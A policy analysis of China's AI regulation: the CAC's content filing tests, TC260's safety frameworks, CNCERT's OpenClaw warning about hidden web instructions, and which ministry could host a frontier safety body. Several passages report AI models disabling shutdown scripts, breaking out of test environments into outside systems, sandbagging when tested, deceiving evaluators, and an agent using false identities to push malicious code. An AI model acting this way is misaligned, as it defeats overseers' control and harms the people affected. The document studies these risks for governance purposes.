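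The second phase was to focus on false information, impersonation, harm to children, violent and indecent material, and the use of AI to run coordinated networks of accounts. The OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives later results of 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps. The number of posts is lower than in July, so these results cannot be a running total for the whole campaign and may cover only the second phase. They also come from a machine-written summary, so the July figures are safer to use.

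A similar campaign in 2025 dealt with just over 3,500 products between April and June, according to The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). The 2026 figure is four times as high. The increase could reflect stricter enforcement, market growth, or the CAC counting more kinds of product.

On this evidence, China can require tests before release and act against companies that ignore the rules. The CAC has a legal duty to enforce the rules, numerical pass marks for the tests and offices in every province, and app stores check for a filing number. A national safety body would take years to build all this from scratch.

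It is less clear how well the system would work against a leading developer. The July totals cover websites, apps and agents, but not how many models the CAC refused or delayed. They also show that thousands of products that broke the rules had reached the public. CSET doubts that the regulator can enforce the stricter parts of the standard when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and change their models so quickly. Sending back a flagship model for weeks would do far more political and commercial damage than removing an obscure app.

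### Capabilities, internal use and weights released abroad

The 31 risks do not include the ability to carry out a cyberattack, design a pathogen or evade human control. Some dangerous answers would still count against a model, for instance as promoting terrorism or harming somebody's health. But the assessor only records that the answer was unacceptable and does not measure how much it would help an attacker. To protect the model itself from attackers, the standard also requires checks for backdoors (hidden weaknesses planted in a model) and defences against malicious inputs.

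CAC official Wang Lihong warned in September 2026 that the danger was moving from harmful content to autonomous actions, according to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*. TC260 and CNCERT have started to work on such risks. But Asia Society's mid-2026 analysis, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, concludes that Beijing has no frontier AI evaluator with clear powers.

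Another gap is in the 2023 measures. Article 2 limits them to services for the public in mainland China and expressly exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. The exemption was not in the April 2023 draft, and adding it gave developers more freedom to experiment.

The exemption makes sense for content, because a model used only inside the company cannot spread rumours to the public, but it makes much less sense for loss of control. A laboratory may train its most capable model, connect it to its own computers and use it for AI research for months before any launch. Data and cybersecurity laws still apply during that time, but the CAC's test of the model does not. Wang mentioned recent incidents at several technology companies in which frontier models broke out of their test environments and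 got into outside systems. These happened during safety tests, when a Chinese developer with no public service would not have to file anything.

Models released abroad raise a related problem, because a developer can publish a model's weights, the numerical values that anyone with enough computing power can use to run a copy. A company that offers the model as a chatbot in China has to file that service, but the measures do not clearly require it to file anything if it only posts the weights on a foreign platform. One could argue that they do, since people in China may be able to download the weights too, and the standard's definition of a provider covers chat windows, programming interfaces "etc." But that definition is about services, and a file that people download and run themselves is hard to fit into it.

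Filing the domestic chatbot would not solve this. Users abroad can run the weights without the service's monitors and keyword filters, and they can retrain the model to stop refusing. The developer cannot recall the copies if somebody later finds a dangerous capability. To catch a dangerous model in time, officials would need the right to test it before the company published the weights, whether or not anyone in China would use it.

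## How the same regulator has taken up loss of control and misuse

Since September 2024, bodies under the CAC have written about risks well beyond those covered by its filing test, including weapons, automated cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. Their main text is the AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of risks and countermeasures that TC260 publishes each September during the national cybersecurity week. Companies don't have to follow it, but it shows in detail which risks the regulator's experts take seriously, and later standards may draw on it.

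### Three versions of the framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* sorted risks into two broad groups, flaws in the technology itself and harm from the way people use it, and matched each kind of risk with technical and managerial measures. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, this first version already included the severe risks that AI might help malicious actors learn how to make nuclear or biochemical weapons and, in an extreme case, might become self-aware and escape human control. Geopolitechs compares this version to a declaration because it was mostly goals and principles.

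CNCERT organised the drafting of version 2.0, released in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call it a standards roadmap that shows growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. It still lists the spread of weapons knowledge as a risk. The drafters added a third group of risks covering wider effects on society, such as those on jobs and ethics, according to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a commentary on the South Korean site OhmyNews. They wrote more than 30 guidelines for the stages of a system's life, such as keeping the ability to restore an earlier version of a model during development. Version 2.0 also introduced principles for grading risks, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

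The largest change on loss of control came a year later, when TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) listed it among the flaws of current models as well as among the distant effects on society. The framework describes models that take system permissions without authorisation, deceive their evaluators, hide their real abilities and refuse instructions. It cites reported cases in which a model disabled the script meant to shut it down, deliberately did worse when it recognised a test, or broke into real outside systems to improve its score. The preface also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that its speed and direction may exceed what people can foresee and control.

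TC260 now gives cyber misuse its own heading. It expects attackers with little skill to launch complex attacks by giving orders in ordinary language, and defences built on fixed rules to fall behind. It separately addresses the case where an agent launches an attack without being told to, in order to complete a legitimate task. It also notes that users can remove the safeguards from open-source models and that the developer cannot repair every copy.

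Version 3.0 grades risk by the setting in which people use a system, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. OhmyNews reports that there are five risk levels. A powerful model that only its developer runs would presumably score low on scale, so its grade would depend heavily on how TC260 measures intelligence.

### The statement of 1 September 2026

Two weeks before the launch of version 3.0, Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, set out five groups of AI risk at a press conference. 光明网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) carries the statement in full:

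- weaknesses in the technology, such as opaque reasoning and biased training data
- leaps in capability that upset existing cyber defences, and extreme loss of control
- agents with deep access to users' computers, which attackers can take over
- misuse, covering harmful information, biology and genetics, and the loss of jobs
- "technological hegemony", by which she meant export controls, false test reports about other countries' models, and the spread of foreign values through training data

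Wang based her warning about loss of control on the recent incidents at large technology companies, not on speculation, and called for high vigilance. Her warning goes well beyond the 2024 reference to a self-aware machine.

Wang was vaguer about biology. She said that AI makes it easier to enter fields such as biology and genetics and that this could lead to breaches of research ethics, but she did not mention weapons or pathogens. The archive of *AI Safety in China* shows that Concordia AI headlined its brief on the regulator that month "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks". If the brief refers to Wang's statement, the headline slightly overstates what she said about biology. Her complaint about false test reports could also matter for a safety body, because she treated an unfavourable evaluation from abroad as a hostile act.

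### From a list of risks to a legal duty

A risk on TC260's list creates no duty for developers until it has passed through several kinds of document. Officials can skip a step or change the order.

| Step | Effect on a company | Severe risks, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | None | Versions 1.0 to 3.0 |
| Plan for standards | None, but shows which standards to expect | First edition, January 2025 |
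| Practice guide | Advice | Guide on emergency response; draft on the agent OpenClaw |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | Voluntary, unless a regulator relies on it | Agent safety and risk grading among the 2026 priorities |
| Mandatory standard (GB) or regulation | Binding | No general duty to test for dangerous capabilities |
| Filing requirement | No public launch without acceptance | Content test only |

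Practice guides are the quickest of these to produce. In a January 2026 draft on AI applications, TC260's secretariat describes them as technical documents that publicise standards and offer practical guidance. A recommended standard can have more influence, as the content standard does in the filing process.

For content, the binding generative AI measures of 2023 already required a safety assessment, so the later standard only had to set the numbers. For severe risks, TC260 has produced a detailed catalogue first, but there is no legal duty that a capability standard could be tied to.

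Technology analyst Poe Zhao makes a similar point in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, published in The Indian Express. Under Version 3.0, developers should check safety during training, but no independent evaluator has an enforceable right to see that training. The binding measures let regulators inspect training data and algorithms, but only where a company provides a service to the public.

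The legislature came closer to a general mandate in October 2025, when it added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. In the article, the state promises to strengthen the monitoring and evaluation of AI risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* found no new obligation for developers in the article. A ministry could still cite the article as a basis for more detailed rules.

### Who writes the standards

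TC260 set up a working group for AI safety, WG9, in March 2026. Until then, a group for emerging technologies had handled AI safety along with other subjects such as quantum computing. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs WG9. According to *AI Safety in China*, his four deputies come from CNCERT, CAICT, a research institute of the public security ministry, and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center.

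Although TC260 works under the CAC's guidance, the group includes people from MIIT's think tank and the police, and its leader heads a laboratory that tests for severe risks. In the group, agencies that cannot give each other orders can at least agree on a technical text. At the first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested that countries might recognise each other's test results.

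The standards that TC260 listed as priorities in April are less ambitious. They cover the following subjects:

- the grading of AI applications by risk
- the maturity of an organisation's safety work
- chatbots that imitate people
- agents
- guardrails, which block harmful inputs and outputs
- the protection of data and personal information

The work on grading and agents could lead to capability tests, but none of the six titles mentions them. WG9 also has to propose a system of AI safety standards. The existing plan, from January 2025, implements version 1.0 of the framework, and TC260 had not updated it by April 2026, seven months after version 2.0 came out. A new plan would show which risks in version 3.0 the group means to write standards for.

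### CNCERT and emergencies

CNCERT deals with problems after they appear. It watches for cyber threats, warns the public and coordinates the technical response. Its work on AI became widely known in March 2026 through its warning about OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands and use files on its owner's computer. CNCERT said that hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent leak data, that the agent could misread what its user wanted, and that some of its plug-ins were malicious. Readers forwarded a *People's Daily* report on the warning more than 100,000 times. CNCERT then wrote separate guidance for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers.

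MIIT's vulnerability database had also warned about OpenClaw in early February, and the state security ministry published its own manual a week after CNCERT. This advice reached the public quickly, but nobody had clear responsibility for the subject.

TC260 had already written a practice guide on AI emergencies in September 2025. It sorts incidents into harmful content, data security and cyberattacks, and grades them on four levels by the importance of the service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. Examples include mass disinformation that threatens national security at the highest level and a mass leak of sensitive personal data at the second-highest. Under the guide, companies are to prepare a response team, watch the model's inputs and outputs, contain an incident by suspending the service or retraining the model, and report significant cases to regulators. Concordia AI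 found no reference to loss of control in the guide.

The grading would also overlook many near misses. In July 2026 Britain's institute gave advanced agents a cybersecurity task, and in 10 of 122 runs they took unauthorised actions against real projects or people. One agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece. With no loss to count, a Chinese company could grade such an episode at the lowest level or not at all, even though a safety body would want to hear about it at once.

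### Could the filing system carry a capability test?

The CAC could in principle add capability tests to the procedure it already runs. The two kinds of test differ at almost every step.

| | Content test | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Single questions from a bank | Long tasks with tools, such as an attack on a simulated network |
| Skills | Knowledge of the rules and of sensitive subjects | Expertise in cyberattacks, biology or model behaviour; engineers to build the test environment |
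| Computing power | Modest: 1,000 answers for each sample | Much higher: long runs, repeated many times |
| Secrecy of the questions | Provider writes its own bank; officials add their own questions | Developer must not see the tasks, and some are dangerous to publish |
| Pass mark | An average over many answers | A limit on what the model can do at its best |
| Timing | Before public launch and after "important" updates | During training, before internal use and before release of the weights |

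The pass mark is the hardest part to adapt. Suppose a model succeeds at a serious cyberattack once in every 20 attempts. That 5% rate would be well within the content standard's limit of 10%. But an attacker can keep trying, and 50 independent attempts would give a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). A capability test therefore needs a separate limit for each danger, and experts have to judge how much harm a single success could do.

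A good result is also harder to trust. A chatbot that gives 1,000 acceptable answers has shown that it can answer acceptably, whereas a model that fails to break into a network may lack the skill or may have recognised the test and underperformed. TC260 acknowledges this problem in version 3.0. Testers can reduce it by switching off safeguards and giving the model more tools and time, as the British institute did when it allowed internet access and disabled some of the providers' protections. They need deeper access than the public has to a finished chatbot, and a secure place to work, because a careless test could cause an incident.

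The filing system's greatest strength is its legal force. The CAC could accept an application only once the provider had submitted a capability report. It could also keep testing with questions the provider has not seen.

Officials could extend the refusal test to some kinds of misuse by adding requests for malware or dangerous biological methods to the questions that a model must decline. This would take little extra work. In its emergency guide, TC260 already counts an AI system that shares hacking techniques as a content incident, so the existing system can treat misuse as one more type of forbidden answer. Loss of control does not fit this approach, because an agent that copies itself to another server may never write a forbidden sentence.

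In early 2026, CAICT tested agents that run on users' own devices and found that they seldom produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. In February, CAICT had added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its AI Safety Benchmark, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these areas.

Provincial offices, which do the first review, are poorly suited to testing for loss of control and misuse. Their staff can check documents and question a chatbot, but few are likely to know how to run a simulated cyberattack. The most sensitive test tasks also should not circulate among dozens of offices. A single national laboratory could run the tests and send its findings to the CAC. Setting when the tests take place would require a new rule that also covered models used internally and weights posted abroad.

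CAC staff have described a division of labour that could suit capability tests. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes company self-assessment, third-party verification, and reviews and spot checks by the regulator. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, says regular professional testing is still missing for contaminated training data, hidden weaknesses in open-source components and the strength of guardrails. Testing for deception or self-replication is further from the CAC's present work than any of these, so the CAC would probably have to rely on outside laboratories for it for years.

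### A frontier-risk authority or a new vocabulary

These texts can be read as showing that the CAC is becoming China's authority on frontier risk. Its officials now describe dangerous behaviour in much the same terms as Western laboratories, both in a published framework and at a press conference. The launch notice for version 3.0, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names the cyberspace academy and the CAC's data and technology centre among the drafters, so the knowledge extends beyond CNCERT. If the leadership wanted capability tests soon, adding them to the filing system would be quicker than building a new agency.

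The more sceptical reading is that the CAC has adopted new vocabulary while its mandate is still about content. The compulsory test still covers the same 31 risks. Geopolitechs argued in 2025 that the CAC was in no hurry to write more binding law and used TC260's yearly updates to keep its influence. The CAC's newest binding rules, from July 2026, deal with human-like chatbots. Version 3.0 includes new material on loss of control alongside older political concerns. According to OhmyNews, its risks include "cognitive warfare", damage to cultural diversity and information that threatens ideological security. TC260 also classes foreign export controls as a safety risk.

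Other parts of the state give similar weight to politics. In a magazine article in September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six AI risks, with political security first and cyberattacks second. Loss of control was not one of the six headings, according to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. *AI Safety in China* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank had earlier ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The incidents of summer 2026 may have changed that judgement.

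The sceptical reading fits the binding rules better, but it defines the CAC's mandate too narrowly. The CAC also regulates cybersecurity, which is the area Wang Lihong works in. Dealing with AI-assisted hacking and badly secured agents would be a natural extension of her bureau's job. The CAC will probably act first on those risks, and on biological risks to the extent that it can treat dangerous instructions as forbidden content. There is much less reason to expect it to inspect models that a company uses only for its own research.

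Stronger evidence of a frontier-risk authority would be a standard that limits capability, with a rule that makes meeting it a condition of filing, or a duty to report loss of control even when it has caused no damage. Funding and staff for a test laboratory under CNCERT or the CAC's data centre would also be evidence. More speeches, a version 4.0, or even a content standard with new questions about pathogens would fit both readings.

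A check on open weights before release would be especially telling because it would extend the CAC's role beyond services for the Chinese public. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for new laws and risk-monitoring systems. He also reaffirmed his support for open-source AI, but Trivium China's *Regulating Open Source* says stronger controls on open-weight releases could follow. If the CAC held back a leading company's model because of its capabilities rather than its output, the sceptical reading would be very hard to defend.

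## Which ministry or Party body could be the host

The CAC can keep a model off the market, but it would need outside laboratories to find out what the model can do. CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have the staff to do that testing but no power to stop a release. Asia Society calls this mismatch the "expertise-authority gap" and argues that it may be a more immediate problem than mistrust in the planned AI talks between China and the United States. A national safety body would face the same gap at home, and much would depend on which ministry or Party body it belonged to.

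The United States also has a gap between expertise and authority. The testing centre inside NIST has more experience of evaluating frontier models than any other part of the American government, but it cannot license them. The cyber and intelligence agencies have more authority, but they know more about networks and adversaries than about how models behave. The Americans have narrowed the gap in one field. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested, in a Top Secret setting, whether Anthropic's models could help someone seeking nuclear or radiological weapons. Asia Society sees no sign that Chinese testers have similar arrangements with the police or with cyber and biosecurity experts. Chinese testers also don't seem to work as closely with Chinese developers as the American centre's staff do with American ones.

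To close the gap, a host would need money, technical staff, access to the top leaders, and legal power over developers. It would also help if its officials had dealt with foreign governments, and if it were not responsible for both restraining AI and growing the industry. The leadership could give a ministry a budget and a laboratory within a year or two, and a new regulation could give it legal power, but a ministry's main job is much harder to change.

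The choice of host is also political. According to Asia Society, the division of AI among agencies is deliberate. Since the 2022 Party congress, Xi has balanced senior leaders' portfolios instead of giving one leader all of AI. Any choice would slightly upset that balance, because the main candidates fall under different leaders.

### The internet regulator

A safety body could start work soonest inside the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC already effectively licenses public AI services, so the body could demand models from their providers without waiting for a new law.

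The CAC also has a short route to Xi. Cai Qi chairs the commission that the CAC serves, ranks fifth in the Politburo Standing Committee and holds a position in the Central National Security Commission. Asia Society therefore expects AI warnings sent through the CAC to move quickly towards the top leadership. If testers found that a model could disable part of the power grid, their report would go to a leader who deals with both national security and the internet.

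Another advantage of the CAC is that it has no industry to promote and no investment programme that a delayed model would disrupt, so it would have less reason than the economic ministries to approve a dangerous model because a national champion had built it. The work of TC260 and CNCERT shows that its interests now extend beyond content.

The objection to the CAC as host is mostly about its mission. Sheehan describes it as centred on the Party, focused on content and ideology, and largely domestic. Engineers studying loss of control would work for officials who handle political emergencies every day. A forbidden answer about Party history can spread within an hour and embarrass the regulator, whereas a model that hides its abilities may cause no visible trouble for years. If staff and computing power were short, the CAC would probably put the political problem first.

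Censorship and safety research also share some techniques. A method that stops users from coaxing nerve-agent instructions out of a model will also stop them from coaxing out an answer about Tiananmen. Foreign institutes would know this before sharing such a method with the CAC, and some would have trouble defending the exchange to their parliaments.

As far as Sheehan knows, the CAC has not worked much with foreign officials on technical or regulatory questions, though it dealt extensively with American technology companies in the early 2010s, when they still hoped to enter the Chinese market. It took part in the first government talks on AI between China and the United States, in Geneva in May 2024, but so did the NDRC, MIIT and the science ministry, so its attendance does little to distinguish it from the other possible hosts.

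In 2023 the leadership took part of data policy away from the CAC to promote growth, so it too might hesitate to put the country's most valuable models under such a restrictive agency.

### The planning ministry

The NDRC's work on AI began with infrastructure. Its early projects included "Eastern Data, Western Compute", which uses data centres in western China to serve the east, and it now works on an integrated national computing network. According to Sheehan, the gap with the United States alarmed China's leaders after the release of ChatGPT. They had spent 2020 to 2022 cracking down on their own technology companies, and now reconsidered how to balance control and development. This was apparently why they gave the NDRC its coordinating role, which seems to have begun as a way to catch up, with no particular connection to safety.

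Because the leadership never published the coordinator's role, outsiders cannot tell what happens when a ministry ignores the coordinator. Asia Society offers one clue about who does the coordinating. A leading group on the semiconductor industry reportedly has its office at the NDRC, with a separate AI organisation under Huang Ru, a microelectronics expert and NDRC vice-chair. A vice-chair also heads the cross-government working group that Sheehan has heard of but cannot confirm. The two bodies could be parts of one arrangement, though neither account connects them.

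Whatever the arrangement, the NDRC would give a safety body more influence than an ordinary ministry could. The commission attracts talented officials and has a large say in state spending. It could pay for a test laboratory and perhaps secure computing power for it on the national network.

The NDRC's patrons are powerful but not in a single chain of command. He Lifeng, a vice premier, was its vice-chair and then chair between 2014 and 2022, and his protégé Zheng Shanjie runs it now. He Lifeng also handles economic relations with the United States, opposite Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The NDRC is formally in the portfolio of Ding Xuexiang, though, who outranks He Lifeng. The NDRC can get a hearing from both men, but if they disagreed about a model, it might have to wait for someone above them both to decide.

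The NDRC lacks testers. Asia Society points out that the NDRC isn't primarily a technical agency and that its AI work concerns data centres and industrial policy, not frontier model safety. It would have to borrow testers, most obviously from the members of CnAISDA, which reportedly already sits under it.

The NDRC also has no clear right to demand a model from a developer. It signs the main AI regulations after the CAC, and its role in cases where AI companies restructure overseas gives it some leverage over them. But the experience of the National Data Administration, which is under the NDRC, suggests that leverage may not be enough. The administration is supposed to build a national data market, so it needs to know what data the big technology companies hold. Its early attempts to draw up an inventory reportedly met resistance because the data are commercially valuable. A developer would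 probably guard an unreleased model even more closely. The national AI law could solve this problem if it gave the NDRC, or a body under it, the right to receive companies' risk disclosures and test their models.

The NDRC's largest disadvantage as a host is that it leads the AI Plus programme, which the State Council set out in August 2025. The State Council's document contains six key actions and eight supporting measures, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Establishing a Multi-Party Co-Governance Pattern to Promote the Safe and Orderly Development* (2025). Cowhig summarises the six actions as AI for science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and global cooperation. If it also hosted the safety body, the NDRC would have to decide when a model was too dangerous to use while being responsible for getting AI into factories, hospitals and government offices, and every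 delay would count against its own results.

A defender of the NDRC could argue that its role in promoting AI Plus would make its warnings more credible. Other ministries can dismiss a warning from the CAC as the habit of a regulator, but they would take notice if the NDRC held back a model against its own interests. The argument is reasonable as long as the testers' findings reach the leadership unaltered. If the officials in charge of the rollout could edit or withhold a bad result, nobody above them would know that there had been a choice to make. A safety body under the NDRC would therefore need the right to report to the leadership without going through the NDRC.

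### The industry ministry and its two benchmarks

MIIT has better access to testers than either the CAC or the NDRC. CAICT, its think tank, launched an AI safety benchmark in April 2024 and has updated it since. In July 2025 CAICT published a safety assessment of coding models, which ChinAI summarises. It covered 15 models, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable", apparently the best grade.

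Some of CAICT's other results concern forbidden content, even though it belongs to the industry ministry. With Ant Group, a financial technology company, it tested the full-size version of DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6% of the model's reasoning processes involved sensitive categories. It called this a new type of content risk. It also reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output tripled (a 200% rise) when testers tried to lure it into misbehaving. Without the starting rate, it is hard to know how serious this was.

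CAICT published most of these results without naming the models, so they show what is wrong with Chinese AI in general but hardly help anyone deciding whether to deploy a particular system.

CAICT planned to run tests in June and July for the companies that registered in 2026, and promised certificates and published results afterwards. The programme covered AI smartphones, platforms for developing large models and automated tests of agents. It also included an "AI coding autonomy rate", which, judging by its name, measures how much programming an AI system does by itself. This may be the test most relevant to loss of control, because a system that can write software unaided could also help to build its successor.

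A company that expects a bad grade does not have to register, and the rules do not otherwise require it to find out how it would do. According to an interview ChinAI cites with Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It relies mainly on researchers' ethics and on their reporting promptly to the government.

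CAICT gets companies to take part through the AI Industry Alliance, which it helps lead. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, the online summary of Elmgren and Guest's paper, says this position probably gives CAICT a high degree of influence over the industry. However, that influence depends on the companies' goodwill, which gives CAICT a reason not to embarrass companies it needs to test again. CAICT also acknowledges in its January 2026 research report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, that safety testing is becoming harder and that traditional management methods do not fit AI well.

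MIIT's second benchmark comes from a different organisation, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre. On 13 July 2026 the centre asked companies and experts to help build it. As Chen reported, it is to measure six qualities:

- content safety
- value alignment
- robustness
- fairness
- privacy protection
- trustworthiness

The centre plans to combine human oversight with stress tests and fuzzing, which feeds a system large numbers of odd or faulty inputs. It wants to reduce false statements, data leaks and "jailbreaks", the prompts that get round a model's safeguards. When it published the notice, it was still recruiting partners and had no results.

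The benchmark is to cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the CAC's content standard, and the centre says it wants to support industrial compliance, so it has probably adopted the CAC's list. If so, the benchmark will help companies prepare for a test they already face, but will add little on cyberattacks, deception or escape from human control. Two organisations under the same ministry would then be testing models for safety, but only CAICT would be moving towards testing for the dangers that a national safety body would be set up to find.

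In other respects MIIT resembles the NDRC with less power. It signs the CAC's regulations but does not decide on filings. The vice premier who oversees it, Zhang Guoqing, sits on the Politburo but not on its Standing Committee. He represented China at the Paris summit in 2025, so this part of the government has some experience of AI diplomacy. MIIT has influence over computing infrastructure and hardware standards, and its job is to strengthen Chinese industry. It would be a natural home for the laboratory but poorly placed to stop a release, because it would have to persuade the CAC first and then confront the companies it is supposed to help.

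### The science ministry since 2023

A few years ago the Ministry of Science and Technology would have been the obvious choice. It probably led the drafting of the 2017 national AI plan and certainly led its implementation. Its expert committees then published principles for AI ethics and governance, and Sheehan finds that the principles' language still influences major documents, including the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative.

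The science ministry also led the early push for compulsory ethics reviews in sensitive areas of science, including AI. But MIIT took the lead when the government issued the final regulation on these reviews in 2025.

A 2023 reform made the Ministry of Science and Technology the office of the Central Science and Technology Commission. The ministry gave up side responsibilities, such as agricultural technology, and concentrated on strategy, reforming the research system and "chokepoint" technologies, for which China depends on foreign suppliers. People at the ministry told Sheehan that it is now supposed to be China's version of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president but does not inspect companies.

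As a potential host for a safety body, the ministry came out of the reform with better access to leaders but less control over regulation. Through Ding Xuexiang's commission, it can explain to the leadership where AI research is heading, including long-term dangers that filing forms don't cover. It still funds major research projects, so it could pay for work on loss of control without a new mandate. Foreign officials also know the ministry, and one of its vice-ministers, the former AI scientist Wu Zhaohui, was sent by China to the first AI safety summit, in Britain in 2023.

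The commission also looks for local policy experiments and expands selected ones through the ministry and the provinces' own science committees, according to Asia Society. Shanghai and Beijing already have safety bodies that would like a national role, and this procedure could give one of them that role without a contest between ministries. Neither body seems to have used it so far.

The Ministry of Science and Technology is still involved in AI governance. MLex's *China outlines plan to tighten AI governance, boost core technologies breakthroughs* (2025) reports an October 2025 briefing in which the minister, Yin Hejun, described the country's plans for the next five years. He said that China would step up AI governance and refine its laws, policies and standards for application and ethics, and he promised breakthroughs in core technologies. He claimed no new powers over developers for his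 ministry. Without such powers, it could sponsor a research institute but would struggle to run a testing authority.

### State security and the police

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on AI in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine that the CAC manages. He listed six risks: threats to political security, cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, other countries' technological dominance, strain on social governance and the changing nature of war. The Chinese text, which the financial site 金融界 carried as *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that cyber conflict is becoming automated. He also complains that Chinese users put sensitive information into foreign AI products.

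Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports that Chen sees the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and rivalry between states. He took a similar view of wider threats in an April article for the Party journal *Qiushi*, which listed the technology contest between great powers alongside subversion, separatism, terrorism and espionage, according to Trivium China's *China’s spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026). In the September article, the danger comes largely from foreign models, hostile forces and careless users. The risk that Chinese laboratories might lose control of their own systems is not a main concern, although a national safety body would have to watch those laboratories first.

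Chen also proposed that China "establish and improve" an AI *anquan* supervision platform, strengthen risk monitoring and early warning, and regularly publish guidance for companies and government departments, according to *Lianhe Zaobao*'s *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* (2026). The article names no agency as the platform's owner. The platform could be an organisation with inspectors or a computer system that collects reports, and the phrase "establish and improve" leaves unclear whether part of it already exists. *Anquan* can mean either safety or security, so the platform could be mainly a tool against spies and hackers.

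Chen's article is good evidence that his ministry wants more supervision of AI, but poor evidence about who would do the supervising. The ministry had already asked for tighter AI laws, according to Cai in *China's spy agency warns of national security threats from AI technology*. The article's appearance in the CAC's official journal is weak evidence that the CAC and state security had agreed on a plan, because Chen had written for the journal before, as Liu reported in *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure*.

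Both security ministries have skills that the civilian candidates lack. State security has intelligence and cyber specialists. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, has a cybersecurity bureau that enforces the "graded protection" system for company networks. Because these powers concern networks, they presumably apply even if a company doesn't offer a chatbot to the public. The police might gain access to a laboratory that the CAC's rules on public services don't cover. They could check whether its computers were secure, but wouldn't necessarily have the right to test the model running on them.

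A security host would also make classified testing easier. Testers who find that a model can break into a power station should not publish the method, and they may need secret information about the station to run the test.

A safety body hosted by the Ministry of State Security would be less open. The government created the ministry in 1983 by merging the police's counter-intelligence department with the Party's investigation department. One motive was to counter foreign infiltration as the country opened up, according to an essay in China Leadership Monitor. An organisation with that history would find it hard to invite foreign testers in and exchange findings with them.

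The revised counter-espionage law would add to the difficulty. It forbids people to obtain documents, data and information "related to national security and interests" without permission, according to South China Morning Post's *China needs to ‘proactively defend’ against spies, state security minister says*. If state security controlled the tests, a Chinese scientist would have good reason to assume that the ban covered every result. Many scientists would stop discussing the subject with foreigners, including some who now do so through CnAISDA. The public would still get the advice on safe use that the ministry already publishes, but would probably learn very little about which models had failed.

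American experience also suggests that a civilian testing body can become secretive once security agencies set the terms. The executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process, under the national security agencies, for judging the cyber abilities of advanced models. Developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. In the same month, officials told the testing centre, which belongs to a civilian department, to stop publishing its evaluations while they put the order into effect, according to press reports cited by Asia Society. Similar control would remove less openness in China, where civilian testers already publish mostly anonymous results, but that openness would also be less likely to return.

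### Dividing the work between the CAC and the NDRC

Sheehan advises Americans to talk to different Chinese institutions about different subjects. He thinks the CAC and its subordinate bodies would be the best counterpart on compulsory testing and technical standards, perhaps at the head of a working group. For AI policy as a whole, he prefers the NDRC, which he also considers a logical leader for the Chinese delegation. His advice concerns whom to talk to, but the same division of roles could also serve as a plan for a host. The CAC would keep its legal power over releases, and the NDRC would provide money and computing power, bring in the other ministries and deal with the consequences for industry.

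The arrangement would need few new powers. It would also make up for some of the two bodies' weaknesses, since the CAC has no growth target and the NDRC has no censors to protect. Its weak point is that the two have the same rank, so neither could overrule the other if the CAC wanted to block a model that the NDRC considered essential to AI Plus.

The two bodies would also still have too few testers. Pairing a content regulator with a planning ministry would not create the evaluator with real authority that Asia Society says is missing. Sheehan partly concedes this when he notes that the Chinese people best placed to engage with Americans often have no real power, and that those with power often have little experience of foreigners or little wish to deal with them.

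Asia Society maps each country's system by five functions (technical evaluation, security review, industrial policy, diplomacy and political approval). It is right that China does not currently combine them in one body, but that is a very high standard. By Asia Society's own account, the United States has not combined them either, and the British institute does useful work without the power to regulate. A Chinese host could work without all five functions, but it would need a guaranteed share of the testers' time and a rule about who must act on their findings and how soon.

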